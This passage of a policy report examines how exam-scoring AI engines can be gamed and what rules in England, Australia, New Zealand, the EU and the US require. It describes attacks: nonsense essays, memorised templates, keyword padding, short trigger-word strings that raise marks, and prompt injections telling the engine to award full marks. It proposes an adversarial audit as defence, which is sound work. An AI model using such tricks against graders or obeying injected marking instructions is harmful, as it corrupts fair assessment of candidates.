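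This evidence would be hard to collect for England's main school exams, the GCSEs taken at about 16 and the A levels taken at about 18. Exam boards write new questions for each session and almost never try them out first, so they have no answers to test an engine on before the real exam. Williamson cites researchers who recommend checking an engine's accuracy on every new exam, even if developers have tested it on many other questions. They admit that this requires human marking and removes much of the engine's benefit.

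Most candidates also write by hand. Software that uses a language model to read handwriting may correct a mistake or replace an odd word with a common one. The engine would then mark a better answer than the candidate wrote.

Williamson expects AI marking to be more practical in English language tests, which repeat the same kinds of task, so an exam board can reuse its evidence. That is probably true, but repeated tasks also helped coaching schools sell one template to everyone who took the Pearson test. The exams where it is easiest to show that an engine works on ordinary answers may also be among the easiest to game.

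### Gaming in the working paper

None of the comments summarised in the table concerns gaming, though Williamson discusses it elsewhere in the paper. Students might learn to write in a bland or flowery style because the engine gives it higher marks. They might also learn more about the engine over the years, so a system that was fair at first would need continued monitoring.

The paper includes some evidence that newer engines can be easier to fool. Lottridge and colleagues compared engines built on Google's BERT with older, feature-based ones. The BERT engines were more likely to give undeserved marks to answers with shuffled words, to off-topic essays, and to on-topic nonsense in complex language, which is what Perelman's BABEL generator produced. Lottridge and colleagues considered it unclear how well such engines would handle unusual or deceptive writing in live exams.

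Williamson ends with seven recommendations, adapted from international guidelines. They cover the reasons for using AI, the skills it measures, its training, its validity and fairness, the choice between human and machine marking, monitoring, and openness about methods. None of them is for exam boards to have people try to trick the engine. The closest advice is in the appendix, where ETS recommends checking how an engine handles "atypical inputs", but these are not necessarily designed to win undeserved marks.

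Openness about how an engine marks could make gaming easier. England's exam boards publish past papers so that students can see what examiners will ask of them, and Williamson argues that the public must also be able to understand how marking works. A clear account of what an engine rewards would help tutors as well as honest students. This is mainly a problem if the engine rewards something other than the skill being tested. If following such an account made students write better, an exam board would have little reason to keep it secret.

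### AI moderation

Ofqual sees more promise in using AI to "complement and quality assure human marking", which includes AI moderation. Williamson says Ofqual particularly supports research on this kind of use.

An engine could address a weakness in human marking by checking every mark. Exam boards train their markers and may monitor their marks statistically, but they have too little time and money to have every answer marked twice. A second person is unlikely to check a mark unless the board selects it for quality control or investigates it after the results come out.

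A person and the engine would mark each answer separately. Software would compare the two marks and flag for a supervisor any answer with an unusually large gap, or any marker whose marks were consistently higher or lower than the engine's. The supervisor could mark the answer again or give the marker more training.

An engine can be useful for this even if it is too inaccurate to mark alone. Suppose the gap between a marker and the engine on a 20-mark question varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 3 marks. Over *n* answers, the uncertainty in the marker's average gap is about

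$$\frac{3}{\sqrt{n}}$$

After 100 answers, the error in a marker's average gap from the engine is 0.3 marks. A marker who is a full mark too harsh would therefore stand out from colleagues, even though the engine's mark for any one answer could easily be 3 marks out. It also doesn't matter much if the engine is too generous to everyone, because the supervisor can compare each marker's gap with the other markers' gaps.

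This explains why AI moderation needs less evidence than sole marking. A wrong warning mostly wastes a supervisor's time, while a wrong mark goes on a certificate. (EU law can also treat software that checks human decisions more lightly than software that makes them.)

But averaging removes only errors that vary from one answer to the next. Suppose the engine gives memorised answers 5 marks too many, and these make up 2% of the answers most markers see but 20% of one marker's batch, because it comes from schools whose students use the same coaching company. Even if everyone marks correctly, this marker will look 0.9 marks harsher than the rest on average, which is three times the uncertainty after 100 answers. The supervisor might then retrain this marker, who saw the most gaming and marked it correctly.

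It would be even worse if the exam board adjusted marks automatically. Adding 0.9 marks to everything this marker had marked would reward the memorised answers and give honest candidates in the same batch unearned marks. Distributing answers to markers at random would mostly prevent this. Ofqual's definition of an assessor covers reviewing marking as well as marking itself, which also suggests that a person should decide whether to change a mark.

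The engine can also make mistakes because of how it was trained. If every marker it learned from was too lenient, it would flag a marker who was correctly strict. If it learned from last year's marks, it might flag examiners who had deliberately changed what they valued. Williamson raises a version of this second problem, that an engine trained at one time could stop a subject's standards from developing. Training it on senior examiners' marks, collected afresh for each exam, would help with both problems.

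Markers may also learn to guess the engine's mark if a supervisor calls them whenever they disagree with it. The gaps between human and engine marks would shrink and the marking would look more consistent, but the human marks would no longer be an independent check. An exam board could test for this by planting some answers that the engine is known to mark wrongly and seeing whether the markers still mark them correctly.

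### Are human markers any better?

After the July 2026 update, the e-Assessment Association, a professional body whose members include technology companies, called for faster progress. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update* argues that human markers are not perfectly consistent, that they get tired and that their standards drift. The association thinks the question should be whether AI can make assessment more accurate and fairer, not whether AI is perfect.

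Human markers also make mistakes, as the disagreements between them in Texas and Estonia show. An exam board that rejected an engine for making any mistakes would have to reject its human markers too.

The Association's best figure for AI is less convincing. The Association describes a project in which AI agreed with carefully checked marks more than 91% of the time, across tens of thousands of answers, and passed uncertain cases to humans. For 50,000 answers, that could still mean nearly 4,500 disagreements. The Association doesn't say how large these were, how often a human would have agreed with the same marks, or whether anybody tried to game the system. It also doesn't say what kind of questions the AI marked, which matters because 91% agreement would be excellent on long essays but not on one-word answers.

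Human and machine mistakes also differ in a way that matters for gaming. Candidates don't choose their marker, so knowing that some markers are lenient is of little use to them. If one engine marks everybody, a tutor can sell the same trick to every candidate. Mistakes by different people also tend to cancel out. If ten people each mark one of a candidate's ten answers, with independent errors of about 1 mark, the total will typically be wrong by

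$$\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2 \text{ marks}$$

If an engine gives 1 mark too many for the same trick in every answer, the total will be wrong by 10 marks.

The public may also see a difference. Williamson cites Paul Newton's argument that people tolerate random mistakes in marking more readily than bias, because random mistakes do not favour anyone. By that standard, a trick that only coached candidates know is much worse than a marker's random mistakes.

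Some philosophers also argue that critics who expect AI to explain its decisions hold it to a double standard, because nobody can fully explain how a human reaches a decision either. Williamson sets out a reply by Jocelyn Maclure, who thinks it is a mistake to compare a machine with a single person. Courts, for example, have procedures that make up for the weaknesses of individual judges, and exam boards have training, common standards and monitoring.

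The e-Assessment Association makes much the same point when it says that assessment "has never relied on a single human judgement". This is true of the system as a whole, but in England most answers are marked by one person, whose marks nobody checks. Maclure's reply would be stronger if exam boards checked more of those marks. The Association also calls human oversight fundamental, so its argument supports AI moderation, which Ofqual already wants to encourage, much more than it supports letting an engine mark alone.

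### Australia: the ministers decide against it

Students in Australia take the National Assessment Program – Literacy and Numeracy (NAPLAN) in years 3, 5, 7 and 9. As the tests moved online, the authority that runs them planned to use an automated scoring engine to mark the writing test. It had tried four suppliers' engines on persuasive essays and reported in 2015 that their marks compared well with those of human markers.

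The New South Wales Teachers Federation, a union, asked Perelman to review the plan. In his 2017 report, he argued that the trial was too small and narrow to justify using an engine, and that machine marking would encourage schools to teach bad writing. The trial used ordinary essays, so good agreement with human markers could not show whether machine marking would have that effect.

Australia's federal, state and territory education ministers decided against machine marking in December 2017, and the decision became public in January 2018. Humans were still marking the writing test in 2025. The decision protected students from the risk of being marked by a bad engine, but it also removed the most pressing reason to test how easily students could game the engines in the trial.

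### New Zealand: an engine marks the writing test

Students in New Zealand have to meet literacy and numeracy requirements to get the National Certificate of Educational Achievement, the main school qualification. One of the usual ways to meet them includes a pass-or-fail online writing test. In 2025 the New Zealand Qualifications Authority began marking this test with an engine, after judging from trials that the engine's marks were about as reliable as human ones. Human markers check some of the results and appear to concentrate on answers close to the pass mark.

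That is a sensible way to find honest mistakes, because an error of one or two marks matters most to a student who has just failed and hardly at all to one who has passed easily. It is a weaker defence against gaming, because a trick that lifts a failing answer well above the pass mark might escape notice, as with the borderline checks suggested for Estonia. Checking a random sample of clear passes would be more likely to catch such tricks.

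A pass or fail result makes it harder for students to learn which tricks work, because they can't see whether a trick gained them two marks or ten. But students who fail can retake the test, and they need a trick to work only once to pass.

### Does a ban replace an audit?

Ofqual's ban gives much of the protection an audit would when a person marks every answer without seeing the engine's mark and the person's mark is final, because a trick that fools only the engine then gains the candidate nothing. An opinion piece in FE News calls the regulator's emphasis on human judgement a safeguard, which it clearly is in this arrangement.

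The protection is weaker if the person only looks over the engine's mark. Williamson cites a legal argument that the machine is still the real decision-maker if a human approves its decisions automatically. An exam board could meet a ban on marking by AI alone by employing such a person, and Williamson says it is for regulators to decide how much human involvement is enough. An audit could help by sending gamed answers through the whole process, including the human check, and counting how many receive undeserved marks.

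Coursework marking is harder to supervise. Teachers may use AI to help, and City & Guilds, an awarding organisation, warns that students could lose track of who is judging their work. The ban also applies to coursework, but neither the student nor the awarding organisation can easily tell whether the teacher read an essay or copied a mark from a chatbot.

Ofqual's ban on AI as a sole marker only postpones the need for an adversarial audit. Ofqual says it needs more information and evidence before it could accept AI in that role, so it may eventually allow it. If that evidence consists of agreement statistics and fairness checks, it will reveal little about gaming, even if Ofqual collects it for years.

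An exam board could still use the delay to run an engine alongside its human markers. No candidate's result would be at risk, and every answer would have a human mark, so the board would have many more human marks to compare against than Texas has. It would still have to supply the gamed answers itself, because candidates have no reason to trick an engine whose marks don't count.

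## What EU law and US testing standards require before use

From December 2027, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, will require suppliers to test and document their scoring engines before exam boards use them. Unlike Ofqual, the EU does not forbid an engine to mark alone. The United States has no equivalent law and relies mainly on a federal review of state tests and on professional standards. None of these rules explicitly requires an adversarial audit of a scoring engine, though Article 15 of the AI Act comes close.

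### Why exam scoring counts as high-risk

The AI Act puts strict duties on AI systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the systems that qualify, including those "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes", as reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* says these systems are classed as high-risk because they can determine the course of a person's education and career, and so their ability to earn a living.

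The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify an engine as high-risk if it marks an exam, or a quiz that contributes to a final grade, but not if it only gives students feedback as they learn. Adding a human marker does not change the classification, which depends on the engine's purpose. Even an engine that only proposes marks is high-risk, so the same rules cover sole marking, hybrid scoring and double marking.

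Some of the engines in earlier sections would be harder to classify if they were used in the EU. The guidelines require an effect on the student's own path, so they might not cover the Texas test, which for younger pupils affects the school but not the pupil's progress. Edgenuity's keyword rule probably wouldn't be covered either, because the Act doesn't treat software as AI if people wrote all its rules. PTE Academic is probably covered even though a company runs it rather than a school, because the guidelines define educational institutions broadly and universities use the scores for admission.

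Pearson's template detector would probably also be high-risk, because it helps decide the mark and the European Commission treats connected AI systems that jointly influence a decision as a single system. It would probably not count as software for detecting cheating, which under the guidelines has to monitor candidates during the test.

### What the supplier has to do

Most duties fall on the provider, which is the company or public body that develops an engine, or has one developed, and supplies or uses it under its own name. The table lists the articles most relevant to gaming.

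| Article | What it requires | Does it require an adversarial test? | Who checks before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9: risk management | Finding foreseeable risks and testing the engine before release | Not by name, but one may be needed to find the risks | The provider |
| 14: human oversight | A design that lets people monitor and overrule the engine | Not mentioned | The provider |
| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Resistance to errors and manipulation | Not by name, but it is hard to show resistance without one | The provider |
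| 43: conformity assessment | Confirming that the engine meets the requirements | Not mentioned | The provider |

Under Article 9, the provider must consider the risks of normal use and of "reasonably foreseeable misuse". A provider could not plausibly call gaming unforeseeable after BABEL, the Pearson templates and the Estonian trial. The provider must also test the engine before release, against measures and thresholds set in advance.

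But the provider sets those thresholds itself, so it could choose a minimum kappa and never test a gamed answer. Article 9 also covers only risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Scoring a good answer too low could clearly affect a student's right to education, while the only people harmed when a bad answer scores too high are rival candidates. The article therefore gives a stronger reason to test for gaming in competitive entrance exams than in exams everyone can pass.

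Article 55 of the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, to conduct adversarial testing to find risks to society at large. Those tests would not show whether a model gives full marks to an essay that contains an instruction to do so. Lawmakers evidently knew the term "adversarial testing" but chose not to use it in the rules for AI that scores exams.

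Under Article 14, the people overseeing an engine must be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, disregard its marks and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware that people tend to trust machines too much. The article doesn't require a person to read every answer, so hybrid scoring like Texas's could probably comply. EU data protection law separately gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions made entirely by machine.

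### Is a candidate an "unauthorised third party"?

It is unclear from the wording of Article 15 whether it covers candidates. The text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, requires high-risk systems to resist "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance" by exploiting weaknesses. A hacker who breaks in and changes a mark is clearly an unauthorised third party. A candidate is also a third party, being neither the provider nor the exam board, but is authorised to submit an answer, so a literal reading of this part of the article would exclude candidates.

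That reading seems too narrow. A bank lets customers type their names into a web form, but a customer who types in a command that deletes its records is still attacking the bank. Similarly, a candidate may answer the question but not instruct the marker. On this broader reading, whether someone is authorised depends on what they do, and the exam's rules would help to settle that. Oddly, an exam board that forgot to ban a trick might then weaken its supplier's duty to resist it.

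Two other passages in Article 15 could cover candidates, whether or not they are authorised. One calls for measures, "where appropriate", against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A prompt injection is such an input, whoever writes it. A provider could object that this passage covers only inputs from unauthorised third parties, because it is in the same paragraph as the passage about them.

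The other passage requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, including those caused by "their interaction with natural persons" (human beings). An undeserved mark for a memorised essay is arguably such an error. But the passage seems written with accidents in mind, and the main remedy it suggests is a backup system.

The table applies the three passages to some familiar tricks.

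| What happens | Unauthorised third party? | Input designed to cause a mistake? | Error from interaction with people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker changes a stored mark | Yes | No | Probably not |
| A candidate tells the engine to give full marks | Probably | Yes | Probably |
| A candidate submits a memorised template | Perhaps, if the rules forbid it | Arguably | Probably |
| A candidate pads an essay | Probably not | Arguably | Probably |

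*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, is weak evidence for the broader reading. Its preamble lists "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties" among the risks that the Act addresses, without the word "unauthorised", but the preamble doesn't change the wording of Article 15. The courts haven't been able to settle the question because the duty doesn't apply yet.

Specialists are still working out what the article means in practice. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) tries to connect the article's legal terms with the terms used in machine-learning research, partly to help the people writing technical standards. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15 — Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, a guide from a German research institute, interprets the article as calling for documented stress tests and protection against adversarial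 inputs.

Even on the broadest reading, Article 15 requires an engine to be resilient but doesn't specify how to test this. A provider could add a guard model, cite the guard's published success rate and never let anyone attack the finished engine. Exam boards have some leverage, because Article 13 requires an engine's instructions to state how robust the engine was in testing. A board could refuse to buy an engine whose instructions report only agreement with human markers.

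### Suppliers assess their own engines

A conformity assessment checks that a product meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. Article 43 requires providers of exam-scoring engines to do this assessment themselves, and no outsider has to test the engine first. The European Union's 2026 amendment confirms that, among the uses listed in Annex III, outside assessors currently handle only biometric systems, such as face recognition. The provider of a scoring engine reviews its own documents and quality controls, signs a declaration and registers the engine in an EU database.

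National authorities can investigate once the engine is on the market and demand the provider's test reports. Fraunhofer FOKUS gives the maximum fine for breaking Article 15 as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The possible fine is a good reason to keep careful records, but an authority would need to suspect a problem before investigating, and candidates who receive undeservedly high marks won't report it.

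*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024* also requires a public exam authority to assess how the engine could affect people's fundamental rights before using it. The authority could include gaming in that assessment, for instance by considering pupils who can't afford coaching, but the Act doesn't require it to try any tricks on the engine.

An exam board that uses a general chatbot as a marker becomes its provider if the developer did not intend that high-risk use, and takes on the duties in the table of articles. Under the amended Article 25, the developer must then tell the board about known weaknesses and give it technical access for testing, unless the developer has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A developer could do this in its terms of use, which would leave the board responsible for a system it can't examine properly.

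The provider has to repeat the conformity assessment if it substantially changes the engine, unless the engine continues to learn and the provider planned the changes and documented them in the original assessment. A company that retrains its engine during the exam season, as Cambium did in Texas, might qualify for this exception. But retraining can introduce new weaknesses, so a trick that failed in the original tests might work on the new version.

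### Software that checks human markers

Article 6(3) exempts some systems from the high-risk rules even though their use is listed as high-risk. One exemption is for software that looks for patterns in past human decisions, or departures from those patterns, and isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without "proper human review". The Act's preamble gives the example of software that finds inconsistencies in a teacher's grading.

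The European Commission's guidelines describe such a tool in more detail. Suppose a teacher has always given high grades for a certain assignment and then gives low ones to a group of students who did it in the same way. The software flags the difference, and a person investigates and decides whether to change the grades. To qualify for the exemption, the software has to meet three conditions:

- The teacher has finished marking before the comparison starts.
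- The software compares the marks with earlier decisions and doesn't work out criteria of its own to propose new marks.
- The person reviewing a flag considers everything the teacher considered, as well as the software's findings.

This exemption seems to cover only some kinds of AI moderation. Software that shows a supervisor two similar answers that the same examiner marked very differently probably qualifies. An engine that marks every answer itself and flags large gaps between its marks and the human ones is less likely to qualify. Its mark is in effect a new assessment based on criteria learned from earlier decisions, which the guidelines rule out. A board might argue that it uses the engine's marks only to find unusual human marks, but that is risky because the guidelines also require the exemptions to be read narrowly.

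The exemption also never applies to software that profiles people, which includes using personal data to evaluate their performance at work. In one of the guidelines' examples, software loses the exemption because it evaluates recruiters' characteristics while checking their decisions. Tracking whether a named marker is harsh looks fairly similar, yet the guidelines exempt a tool that tracks a teacher's grading over time. An exam board would probably be safest if it used flags to correct marks and not to decide which markers to retrain or dismiss.

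Articles 9, 14 and 15 do not apply to exempt software. The provider decides for itself whether its software is exempt, writes down its reasons and registers the software. National authorities can ask to see the reasons, but nobody has to test how the software handles answers written to game the scoring.

### The delay to December 2027

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. On 24 July 2026, the European Union published an amendment postponing them to 2 December 2027 for exam scoring and other uses in Annex III. The EU blamed late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

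The rules will apply to engines already in use by then only if their design changes significantly. An engine qualifies if one copy was sold or put into use before the deadline, and later copies of the same model are treated the same way. Engines intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, but a private language test could keep an unchanged older engine indefinitely. For instance, if Estonia's exam authority started using a language model for the new ninth-grade exam in spring 2027, it could have more than three years before the rules applied.

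It is unclear whether retraining an engine on new questions counts as a significant design change. If it doesn't, an engine could change a great deal over the years without having to meet the new rules.

The law presumes that an engine built to the technical standards meets the corresponding requirements. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard in October 2026, on quality management for organisations that provide AI, and were still developing the rest. A company building a scoring engine therefore had no official European robustness standard to follow.

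The Commission's guidance is also late. The law required guidelines on which systems are high-risk by 2 February 2026, but the Commission did not publish a draft until 19 May. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The draft is not binding, so its guidance on language tests and moderation could still change. The Commission must also issue guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15. Those guidelines would be a good place to make clear that candidates can be attackers.

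### Federal peer review in the United States

US federal law requires states to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from third to eighth grade and once in high school. The tests must be valid, reliable and consistent with recognised professional standards. The US Department of Education checks this through peer review, in which a state submits evidence and outside testing experts compare it with a list of requirements. The department then decides whether the state has met them, and can attach conditions to federal funding if it hasn't.

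*A State's Guide to the U.S. Department of Education's Assessment Peer Review Process* (2018) suggests two kinds of evidence on machine scoring. The first covers whether the scoring method is appropriate, including how developers built, validated and monitored it. The second covers whether its marks are comparable to human ones, for which the guide suggests rates of agreement but sets no minimum.

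The guide allows an adversarial test but doesn't require one. If a state submitted a list of tricks and the marks each one gained, the reviewers would probably find it useful. The guide's separate requirement on test security mainly concerns leaked questions and cheating during the exam.

Peer review is also a poor way to find problems before use. States normally submit their evidence after the first live test, because the evidence includes results from that test. Reviewers read documents and don't attack the engine themselves. They can ask for more evidence, but a report with good agreement statistics gives them little reason to suspect gaming. The process does not cover private tests such as the GRE and TOEFL.

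### The testing profession's standards

The main recognised professional standards are the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published by the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. The associations have since begun work on a new edition. Test makers are expected to follow the Standards, but no agency certifies that they do. The Standards get most of their legal force indirectly, through requirements such as those for state tests.

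Under Standard 4.19, test developers who use automated scoring for complex answers should document what answers at each mark look like, and give the theory and evidence that justify using the scoring engine. The comment on the standard adds that there should be research support before live use, such as agreement with human markers, and evidence that the engine isn't biased against particular groups.

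The comment also warns that publishing every detail of an engine could help coaches raise marks without improving the skill being tested, and allows developers to describe the engine only in general terms. It suggests that independent experts could review the details in confidence. Such a review would be a good opportunity for an adversarial audit, since the experts would know how the engine worked and could keep successful tricks secret. But the review is optional, and the comment describes the experts as judging whether the engine follows the mark scheme fairly, not as trying to trick it.

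Secrecy is also a weak defence on its own, since the Pearson templates spread although candidates never saw how the engine worked.

### Where the usual thresholds come from

The best-known numerical thresholds come from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012) by David Williamson, Xiaoming Xi and Jay Breyer, then researchers at ETS. (Ofqual's working paper is by a different Williamson.) The three recommended checking an engine's agreement with human markers, its average marks and its treatment of different groups.

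The minimum for both kappa and correlation was set at 0.70. A correlation of 0.70 means the engine's marks account for about half the variation in human marks, since 0.70² is 0.49. Below that, more of the variation is unexplained than explained. The threshold is reasonable but somewhat arbitrary.

These figures come from a voluntary framework, but they have spread well beyond ETS. The Texas limits for kappa and average marks on essays match them, and so do two of the limits that Measurement Incorporated used for the Rhode Island tests. The organisation that runs or supplies the test usually checks its own scoring engine against these figures.

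An engine can meet all the thresholds even if gaming is common. Take the invented engine from the first section, with a kappa of 0.85, and suppose that two human markers also agree with a kappa of 0.85. Now suppose that 5% of candidates, spread evenly across groups and levels of ability, use a trick that earns each of them two extra marks. If *p* is the share of candidates who use the trick, *g* is the gain in marks and the standard deviation of honest marks is one, kappa becomes

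$$\kappa = 1-\frac{0.30+pg^2}{2+pg^2} = 1-\frac{0.50}{2.20} \approx 0.77$$

The table gives the other results.

| Check | Threshold | Honest answers only | 5% use the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa between engine and human marks | At least 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Correlation between engine and human marks | At least 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Drop below agreement between two humans | At most 0.10 | 0 | 0.08 |
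| Gap between average engine and human marks | At most 0.15 standard deviations | 0 | 0.10 |
| The same gap within any group of candidates | At most 0.10 standard deviations | 0 | Just under 0.10 |

If 10,000 candidates took this test, 500 would get two marks too many out of five, and the engine would still pass every check. These would also be the results if humans re-marked every answer after a live exam. The engine would do even better in a trial before launch.

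The group check could catch gaming that is concentrated in one place. E-rater's gap on GRE essays from mainland China, for instance, was over five times the group threshold. A failed check like this gives the test's owner a reason to investigate, though it doesn't show whether candidates were gaming the test.

According to the framework, some unusual answers need human attention, but it has no threshold for how many marks a trick may gain or how many gamed answers an engine may miss. Test owners can add such checks, but an engine can meet every published threshold without them.

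### State AI laws

Public accounts of state testing contracts don't mention testing whether candidates can trick the scoring software, and the main state AI laws don't require it. Colorado's law, as passed in 2024, came closest to covering exam scoring. It applied to AI that plays a substantial part in decisions about educational enrolment or opportunities, which could include scoring a test that students need to graduate. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but did not require this kind of testing. Lawmakers postponed the law in 2025, before its duties took effect.

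California's privacy regulator adopted rules in 2025 on automated decisions, including decisions about diplomas and certificates. Businesses have until January 2027 to comply with the rules, which include requirements to tell people about the software and let some of them opt out or appeal. The rules apply to for-profit businesses, so they don't directly cover the state's education department or non-profits such as ETS.

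A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 bans certain harmful uses of AI, such as intentional discrimination. A company can defend itself against a penalty if it discovered its own violation through testing, including adversarial testing. This gives companies a reason to look for violations, but an AI scorer that gives a nonsense essay full marks doesn't violate the law.

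## What the cases share and what a required audit would contain

In most of the best-documented cases, people found the weakness in a scoring engine only after its marks had begun to count.

| Case | Who found the problem | Before or after live use | Requirement beforehand | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-rater, GRE essays | Writers recruited by ETS in 2001; Perelman and three students in 2014 | Before GRE scoring; after | No law, only voluntary professional standards | Flags for odd essays, then a nonsense detector |
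| Edgenuity, keyword rule | A 12-year-old and his mother | After | None known | Unclear |
| Pearson Test of English, trained engines | Pearson's researchers | After | No known test for gaming | Automatic zeros, then human markers |
| Texas, trained engine | School districts disputing low marks | After | Agreement with human marks; an independent finding that the test was valid and reliable | Mass rescoring |
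| Massachusetts, trained engine | A teacher | After | The state's criteria for agreement with human marks | About 1,400 essays rescored |
| Estonia, language models | Researchers | Before | None, because it was a trial | Researchers advised human oversight |
| Australia, four engines on trial | Perelman, reviewing the plan for a teachers' union | Before | No known test for gaming | Ministers kept human markers |
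| England, no engine as sole marker | Nobody | Not in use | Human judgement in marking decisions | The rule remains |

The requirements in the fourth column concern honest answers or the role of human markers, and none required anyone to submit a dishonest answer. England's rule, which Ofqual (2026) restated in January, limits the damage most, but it restricts how exam boards use an engine and doesn't require them to test what would fool it.

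People found most of the problems in live use by looking at individual answers. A mother watched her son do his homework, a teacher read pupils' essays, and Pearson's researchers traced repeated passages to websites. Agreement statistics exposed none of these problems. Looking for problems before live use took few resources. ETS recruited 27 writers, and the Estonian researchers added one sentence to each of 100 essays.

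Marks that were too low led to complaints, rescores and a lawsuit, but marks that were too high led to changes only when the test's owner chose to make them. These are only the cases that became public. They leave out engines that nobody has attacked and weaknesses known only to a tutor, so they can't show how common such weaknesses are.

### An audit in nine parts

Published work already describes much of what a required audit would need, but no law or standard that applies to these engines combines it. In the table, "published" means researchers or testing bodies have used or recommended the practice. "Inference" means the practice follows from the cases or from ordinary statistics but is not an established requirement.

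| Part | Minimum | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers' knowledge | Separate attempts with the knowledge of a candidate, a coach and a developer | Each published; the combination is inference |
| Attacks | Padding, copied questions, keywords, templates, nonsense and, for language models, prompt injection | Published |
| Number of attempts | At least 300 independent attempts of each kind | Inference |
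| Unusual good answers | At least 300, from real candidates where possible | Some kinds published; the number is inference |
| Human marks | Two markers per answer, who don't see the engine's mark | Published |
| Pass mark | A success rate below about 1% for each kind of attack, with 95% confidence | Inference |
| Independence | Testers whom the supplier neither employs nor chooses | Inference |
| Publication | Results public, working tricks confidential | Confidential expert review is published; the rest is inference |
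| Repeats | After every change to the engine, and every year | Re-marking stored essays is published; repeating the attacks is inference |

### What the attackers know

A candidate in an exam hall knows the question and whatever a coach has taught them. A coach can submit hundreds of practice answers, compare the marks and keep the techniques that score well. A developer knows the scoring engine's features, training data or marking instructions.

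It is reasonable to test an engine using a developer's knowledge of it, even though no candidate has that knowledge, because a trick that is hard to find without it can still be easy to use. In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) used the inner workings of three neural scoring engines to search for short strings of words that would raise the mark of any essay. On one question, adding "loyalty gratitude friendship", which any candidate could memorise, raised every essay's mark on one engine, by half the mark range on average.

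Access to a model's internals can also reveal what its marks don't show. Huang and colleagues examined 25 small language models as they marked answers from a Taiwanese English test. They changed a model's internal activity in the direction associated with one quality, such as grammar, and measured how far the mark moved. It moved about as much when they used the direction for a different quality, such as vocabulary, even in the seven models whose marks agreed best with human ones. An engine that reports separate marks for grammar and vocabulary may therefore be measuring much the same thing twice, and a single trick could raise both marks. The models had at most about 10 billion parameters and no training in following instructions, so engines in live use may behave differently.

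The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that finding no problem doesn't show that the risk is low, particularly if the testers had limited access or resources. It adds that results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they get, how many rounds of attacks they run and what tools the model can use. An audit's record should include all of these details.

### What they try

A required audit could start with two published sets of attacks. Kabra and colleagues, whose paper first appeared as *Calling Out Bluff*, altered 2,600 school essays in 15 ways. Eight added text, such as song lyrics, repeated sentences or false statements. Three deleted text, three changed the grammar, vocabulary or order of sentences, and one replaced the essay with nonsense generated by BABEL. The researchers also varied how much they changed and where.

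The five engines gave very different results. One feature-based engine raised the marks of about 80% of altered essays, while one neural network did so for fewer than 10%. Kabra and colleagues write that almost all the engines gave nonsense essays at least 60% of the available marks, but their figures show this for only three of the five, and one of those three gave well under 60% on one question.

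The engine built on Google's BERT gave nonsense the most consistently high marks, averaging between 87% and 97% of the score range on every question. Its developers had used shuffled paragraphs and off-topic essays to make it harder to fool, but this evidently didn't protect it against BABEL. An auditor therefore still has to test other kinds of attack when an engine resists one.

Singla and colleagues tested three engines on the same public collection of essays. Shuffling the sentences changed the marks by only 2% to 10%, depending on the engine. Adding three well-chosen words raised the marks of 41% to 100% of essays, depending on the engine and question.

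The researchers also ran a small pilot that came close to an adversarial audit. Three language-testing experts and 20 college graduates tried to fool a large testing company's live scoring engines, while the researchers' detectors looked for the attacks. The detectors caught about 92% of most kinds of attack, including nonsense, repetition and invented words, but only 52% of answers with bad grammar or text copied from the question. The accuracy figures imply that roughly half or more of the flags for those two kinds were wrong. This is unsurprising because honest candidates make grammatical mistakes and often begin by restating the question. The paper doesn't report how many marks the attacks gained.

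The failure rates in both papers are out of date, because the engines predate the use of large language models as markers. The lists of attacks are still useful, though an auditor would have to adapt them. For example, deleting an answer's conclusion is a good way to check whether an engine takes account of the whole answer, even though no candidate would do this to win marks.

The following set combines these attacks with gaps that the other cases exposed.

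| Attack | What the testers submit |
|---|---|
| Padding | Repeated paragraphs and empty sentences, at the start, middle and end |
| Copied questions | All or part of the question or source text, with and without a sentence of the tester's own |
| Keywords | Lists of likely terms, the same terms in false sentences, and several rival answers at once |
| Templates | Text from coaching websites, new templates that no detector has on its list, and good answers to other questions |
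| Nonsense | Text made from common words as well as rare ones, and nonsense mixed with sensible paragraphs |
| Prompt injection | Direct instructions and invented marking examples, in every format the exam accepts |

Nonsense essays used for testing should include common words as well as rare ones, because engines differ in what they reward. Singla and colleagues found that some of the rare words BABEL uses most, such as "legerdemain", lowered the marks on their engines, contrary to Perelman's explanation of e-rater. Testers also need several versions of each trick. Yarmohammadtoosky and colleagues fooled their medical engine with 44% of the answers that listed both right and wrong diagnoses, but they cite an earlier study in which the same kind of trick worked 57% of the time.

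The testers should then have time to invent their own attacks. A fixed list can't include attacks that haven't been devised yet, and a supplier who knows the list can train the engine to resist only what is on it.

### What each answer deserves

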